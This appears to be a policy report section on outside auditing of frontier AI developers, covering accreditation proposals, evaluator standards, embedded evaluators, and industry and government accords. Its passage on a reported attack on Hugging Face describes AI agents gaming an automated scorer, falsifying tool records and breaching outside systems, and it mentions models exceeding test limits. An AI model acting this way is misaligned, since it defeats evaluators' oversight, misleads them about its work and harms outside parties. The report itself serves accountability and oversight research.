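Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit version of the PCAOB for AI. This "auditor of auditors" would set standards for the firms and nonprofits that audit developers, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would have final approval of the standards. To reduce any one government's influence, they suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members. Many board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

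Such a body would address the problem in Lerner and Tirole's model, because outsiders would no longer have to work out for themselves which evaluators were too lenient. It could ask a second auditor to repeat part of an audit with the same access and check whether the two agreed. Developers might also welcome such a body, since an accredited auditor would have to protect their secrets or lose its accreditation.

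An AI version of the PCAOB would not by itself bring reluctant developers into review. The PCAOB can concentrate on overseeing auditors because the law already requires listed companies to hire them. Without a similar law for AI, the new body could remove lenient auditors, but developers that had preferred them could then choose not to hire an auditor at all.

Staffing would also be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. The new body would have to recruit some of them, which would leave fewer to do the audits. It would also hesitate to ban an evaluator when so few others are qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics to do part of the work, which would help with both problems but take time.

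### Standards that evaluators have written for themselves

Evaluators have started to set their own terms without waiting for a law. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Their first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for a credible independent evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues' summary of its main requirements, evaluators need at least to be free to ask the model their own questions, and ideally to have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over their scope, methods and how results are presented.

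According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 also bars payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. A careful developer gives up little under these rules, because it can still protect its secrets as long as the report describes the limits on access. If every respected evaluator insisted on the rules, a developer couldn't get easier terms by switching from one to another, but it could still hire a consultant who had never adopted the standard. Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 covers access only for a particular evaluation, so an evaluator who had adequate access this year may not get it again.

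Some evaluators asked for more after Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared six days later, with more than 100 signatories. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The letter sets five conditions:

1. AI companies must not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators keep full editorial control.
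2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak freely to the company's board, and the company can ask only for limited, temporary delays to redact sensitive details.
4. The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding continues if they produce some.
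5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The fifth condition would probably deter the most companies, because senior employees can see nearly everything a rival would want to steal. It would also add the most to a review's value, since evaluators could follow up a suspicion without asking permission each time. The second condition makes a leak more likely but protects the public if one evaluator is too friendly to the company. A company could limit the risk of a leak by giving each organisation deep access to one subject, such as biological weapons, and letting only one of them see how the subjects fit together.

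The letter calls for someone to enforce such conditions but doesn't name an enforcer. Many signatories work for organisations that would gain influence from its proposals, so a developer might see the letter as an opening bid. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators who work inside developers, on the developers' terms, will concentrate on questions that interest developers and neglect everyday harm to the people who use AI. The letter is partly consistent with this view, since it describes embedded evaluation as an addition to public disclosure and wider access for researchers.

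### Three possible designs

In a confidential peer review, the body's own specialists, rather than rivals' engineers, would inspect each member and show the results only to members' leaders. In a published independent audit, the body would assign an outside auditor and publish a summary, including any access the developer refused. A graded body would admit developers after a limited audit and reserve its best benefits, such as a hearing with government, for those that accepted a more extensive one.

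Graded membership seems the best starting point for a review body without legal backing. It can attract a cautious company without presenting a three-week test as proof of safety. Its success would depend on members moving up to higher grades, and they would have little reason to do so unless customers, insurers or officials cared about the grade.

| Design | Who would probably join | Credibility with outsiders | Main weakness |
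|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential peer review | Most leading developers, if they trust the inspectors with their secrets | Low, unless a regulator or insurer can read the results | Members can hide one another's faults |
| Published independent audit | Developers that expect a good result or have a reputation to repair | High, if the body assigns the auditor and reports refusals | The most careless developers stay out |
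| Graded membership | A wider mix, with cautious developers at the lowest grade | Low at the bottom and higher with each grade | Members can stop at the lowest grade and advertise that they belong |

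## What frontier AI developers have agreed to so far

No leading AI developer has yet joined a review body that assigns auditors, publishes their findings and can expel members. Instead, developers have signed joint promises and made separate agreements with outside evaluators. What each company accepted and what it withheld are the most direct evidence of which incentives work in this industry.

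### Promises before 2026

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It brought companies together with universities and campaign groups to discuss the effects of AI and write guidance. It did not inspect its members, so a company risked little by joining. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the partnership had changed member companies' attitudes.

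Governments asked developers for further commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe which risks the company considered intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them.

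The signatories promised much less about outside review. They agreed to have outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, but to consider independent evaluators' results only "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company that involved no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so. The commitments included no payment for evaluators, no right to publish findings and no penalties.

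About ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by early 2025. The strictest commitment was not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the model's risks below the limits it had set. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its own promise to pause is hard to reconcile with this. But the Seoul text let companies change their approach as long as they publicly explained why, and nobody had the power to object. Companies that signed got good publicity alongside heads of government and gave up very little, which probably explains why so many did.

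### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was letting outsiders test its models before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, using the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

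After the attack, OpenAI showed outsiders far more. On July 29, nine days after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, it agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and the findings. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They could not run the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

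The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

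The Decoder reports that METR called for a broader inquiry, in which independent researchers would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months. OpenAI had outsiders confirm what its agents had done but did not let them judge how well the company had managed the risk. Air accident investigators in the United States, by contrast, decide for themselves what to examine and can compel companies to produce records.

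The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to go through the transcripts. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. It also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. But a company gains little from a misleading cut if reviewers can tell readers about it, and the investigators could say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledging it. They wrote that it had not.

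The same openness about limits seems to have gained the investigators more access. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps in this material in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a broader search, to fill the gaps. OpenAI may have wanted a more accurate report because it used the findings in its own account of the attack, but it also had a reason to avoid a published report that called the evidence incomplete.

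The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could cheat on the test. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records the agents had falsified, though only in small experiments. These findings gave other developers specific dangers to look for, but did not show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. The agreement included no penalty if it hadn't.

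Wijk and colleagues refused payment but disclose that they still had a conflict of interest. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future accidents, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

Outside testing can also cause incidents. In an August statement, OpenAI wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of a test in some cases. OpenAI promised to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on safer procedures. Companies have a direct interest in that work even if no customer or official hears about it.

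### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's pledge of September 12 covered much more than a single accident. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". An evaluator with that access could look for problems before an incident, and the company could not choose the questions after learning what had gone wrong.

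Anthropic already had some experience with outside testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 evaluations that METR carried out with developers from March 2023 to September 2026, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The latest, on Claude Opus 5.5, appeared ten days after Amodei's pledge, so Anthropic had probably arranged at least some of it beforehand.

The terms of the new arrangements are less clear, though any assessment by METR will be unpaid, as elsewhere. Anthropic appears not to have published terms as detailed as those Transluce published for its work at OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell who has the final say over what an embedded evaluator publishes about Anthropic, or what happens if the company refuses a request.

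By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz judged that it had not given them everything it promised. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding outside evaluation while people questioned the field's scientific methods and independence.

The participation condition would predict a gap between the promise and the access. Anthropic received much of the praise when it announced the pledge, but it bears the burden each time it opens another set of records. If that explains the gap, reputation was enough to produce the pledge, but the company needs some other reason to carry it out in full. The gap may also be temporary, because a company needs time to give outsiders safe access to its most sensitive systems.

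### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI followed with its four agreements in November. ITPro describes what each group will examine, and some of the groups have disclosed further terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, some unreleased; training data and records of flagged behaviour; limits on talking to staff |
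| Goodfire | How models change during training, to find and correct faults | Work at OpenAI; mainly advises OpenAI's researchers but will also publish |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments | Focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR takes no payment |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot; OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce lists refused requests |

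Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, which can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR will therefore examine a part of development that the July agreement excluded, and where the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack could have started.

OpenAI still chose the evaluators and agreed with them on the subjects. METR's own proposal for assessing developers has three parts. Two resemble the work it will do at OpenAI, and the third covers how much AI is speeding up a company's development of better AI. ITPro doesn't mention any assessment of the third part. It is also one of the most commercially sensitive subjects, because the findings could help rivals judge how fast OpenAI will improve.

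Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has a role closer to a consultant's, since it mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic took part in one of Goodfire's funding rounds in 2025. That small investment does not give Anthropic control, but OpenAI has still admitted a company in which a direct competitor has invested, so it must think it can protect its secrets well enough.

No reports had appeared under these agreements by early December. Nothing public suggests that an evaluator can impose a penalty or delay a release. If OpenAI ignores a finding, the evaluator's main remedy is to publish it, if its contract allows.

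California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced the agreements. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI went ahead with the agreements anyway, so fear that a critical report could become evidence does not always keep a developer out of review, even when the legal threat is immediate.

OpenAI wrote that the assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord". ITPro, which quotes the statement, writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. The statement is milder than that. It is compatible with pressure, but also with OpenAI counting work it had already planned toward a second promise.

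### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee compliance. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

At a December 3 meeting, each company agreed with officials to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. Each will also announce by then how it plans to introduce controls that keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a weaker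 promise than the others.

The order of these dates is odd, because the companies can hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards the auditors will check them against. Hiring early would help if the auditors took part in writing the standards, but it would also let each company choose an auditor before anyone knew how demanding the work would be.

The published account does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor can see or who reads the findings, and these details would decide whether an audit meant much. Since each company hires its own auditor, it will presumably also pay that auditor, an arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. A company could also hire an auditor by the end of December without any audit having taken place by then.

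These loose terms may have helped attract Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed a standards body with power over the whole industry. Both companies stood to gain from good relations with a president who objected to new AI laws. The accord is therefore good evidence that a White House invitation can get reluctant companies to sign. It will be better evidence that companies are willing to accept outside review if they hire demanding auditors and let them publish their findings.

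### The Paris call and the Dumfries House principles

In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit names the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, warn others early about dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. They also promised to disclose their most advanced models' abilities, limitations and risks.

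The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration when it appeared, although it remains open to new signatories. BetaKit reports that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, and mentions no arrangement for paying testers or publishing their findings. So far, no company appears to have changed its practices because of the declaration.

Cohere's chief executive had accused the largest American developers of forming a cartel, yet the company signed this declaration alongside two of them, perhaps because governments helped write it. Mistral and Cohere may also have wanted to appear alongside their home governments, which are potential customers.

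King Charles III presented an even milder document, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, at Buckingham Palace on December 4. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principles include a shared responsibility for foreseeable harm, but they are not meant to shape future regulation. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain also wants a global agreement on AI in time for the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Attending the reception did not commit the companies to anything, and it is not evidence that they would accept review.

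### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious self-regulatory organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. Almost everything else known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the technology news site The Information.

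The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the group's target launch date. The group does not appear to have launched by early December.

According to 李's summary of that report, the authority would have four main tasks:

- support tests by outsiders before developers release a model;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
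- decide what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit auditors.

These are sensible tasks for a review body. Clear definitions, for example, would make it harder for a company to claim it had kept a vague promise. But the companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group thought the government's testing centre lacked the resources to examine increasingly complex models, and wanted to add tests. Others would have to work out how to avoid duplicating the centre's work.

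The authority's powers were also unsettled. Stan notes that the companies modelled it on FINRA but had not said how it would enforce its rules. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, it could not stop a developer from releasing a model that failed a test.

After the federal version stalled, the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to unnamed sources cited by The Information. Companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would probably not have asked for federal backing, so the three may have wanted rules that also bound their rivals.

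Funding and governance are still undecided. Demis Hassabis wrote in his July proposal that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because good testers and computing power are expensive. The working group's reported candidates for senior positions include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser.

The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre. Both know the subject well, but both could have conflicts of interest. METR might want accreditation from the authority, which would accredit auditors, and Christiano would be advising a body that judged OpenAI. Some people on the list had not been approached, so these conflicts may never arise.

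One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and officials sometimes create such organisations mainly to answer public worries. The authority could avoid that criticism by publishing its rules on membership, access and penalties before it asks anyone to trust it.

### Who has joined what

The table lists these arrangements with two from earlier sections, the EU code of practice and testing by the US government. A dash means there is no clear public sign that the company takes part, which is weaker evidence than a refusal.

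| Developer | Seoul promises | EU code | US government testing | Embedded evaluators | White House accord | Paris call | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planning it |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planning it |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | No | Planning it |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | — | Yes | — | — |
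| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | No | — | — |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | No | — | Yes | No | Outside first round |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | — | No | Yes | — |
| Zhipu | Yes | — | No | — | No | — | — |
| DeepSeek | No | — | No | — | No | — | — |
| Alibaba | No | — | No | — | No | — | — |

Fewer companies take part in arrangements that require deeper access. Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul promises, five developers have testing agreements with the US government, and only two are known to have admitted embedded evaluators. The participation condition predicts roughly this pattern, since deeper access is a greater burden on a company. The comparison is imperfect because some Seoul signatories, such as Samsung, don't build frontier models and would have little for an embedded evaluator to examine.

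Meta signed the Seoul promises and the accord, neither of which has so far required it to show outsiders anything specific. It stayed out of the EU code and government testing. Mark Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, and Meta's choices are consistent with that view.

Microsoft accepts government testing and signed the EU code but is not part of the accord, possibly only because the White House did not invite it. xAI lets METR use its models but has not announced any embedded evaluators. The number of agreements a company has signed would therefore be a poor measure of how much it reveals.

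Chinese developers are almost entirely absent. The White House would not have invited them to its accord, and an American or European body could offer them little influence over the officials who matter most to them. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance.

METR has also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement.

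### What the timing can and can't show

The 2026 agreements came soon after a security incident or amid political and legal pressure. OpenAI let investigators in less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators 17 days after the investigators' report. The accord came at the end of September, a week after 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of the most advanced AI. OpenAI announced its four agreements in the week of California's lawsuit, the same month as the congressional elections.

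This sequence suggests that the attack mattered, but outside testing began before it. Eleven of METR's 12 partnership evaluations came earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as critical eight months before the attack, and in May OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offered advice on how to run them. The main change after the attack was deeper access. METR had earlier tested a model that was about to be released, whereas after the attack investigators read internal records at OpenAI's offices and evaluators gained access to the training process.

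The date of an announcement can also mislead, because companies negotiate for weeks or months beforehand. California's lawsuit can't have caused OpenAI's agreements, since OpenAI had promised in September to admit evaluators and was finalising contracts around the start of October. The lawsuit may at most have affected when or how the company announced them.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both had serious incidents, were preparing to sell shares to the public, and faced possible new laws. Any of these pressures, or a sincere change of mind about the danger, could have led them to admit evaluators.

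Models from Google and Meta also entered outside systems in 2026, but neither company is known to have admitted embedded evaluators. Both had been publicly traded for years, so they had no initial public offering to prepare for. This is weak evidence that investors mattered, because the two companies' incidents may have been less serious, and four companies are too few to separate the explanations.

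The accord's deadlines fall on either side of early January, when a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers takes office. Companies that have hired auditors by then will be able to argue that a law requiring audits is unnecessary. The companies may have chosen the dates for that reason, or because the end of a month is a convenient deadline. Minutes of the negotiations would show which, but none are public.

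Renewals will be better evidence of companies' motives than first signatures. Transluce's pilot ends in early 2027, and OpenAI will then decide how much its evaluators can see in the next round. If OpenAI widens their access after its share sale and an unflattering report, a desire to please investors or gain publicity will be a less convincing explanation for its actions.
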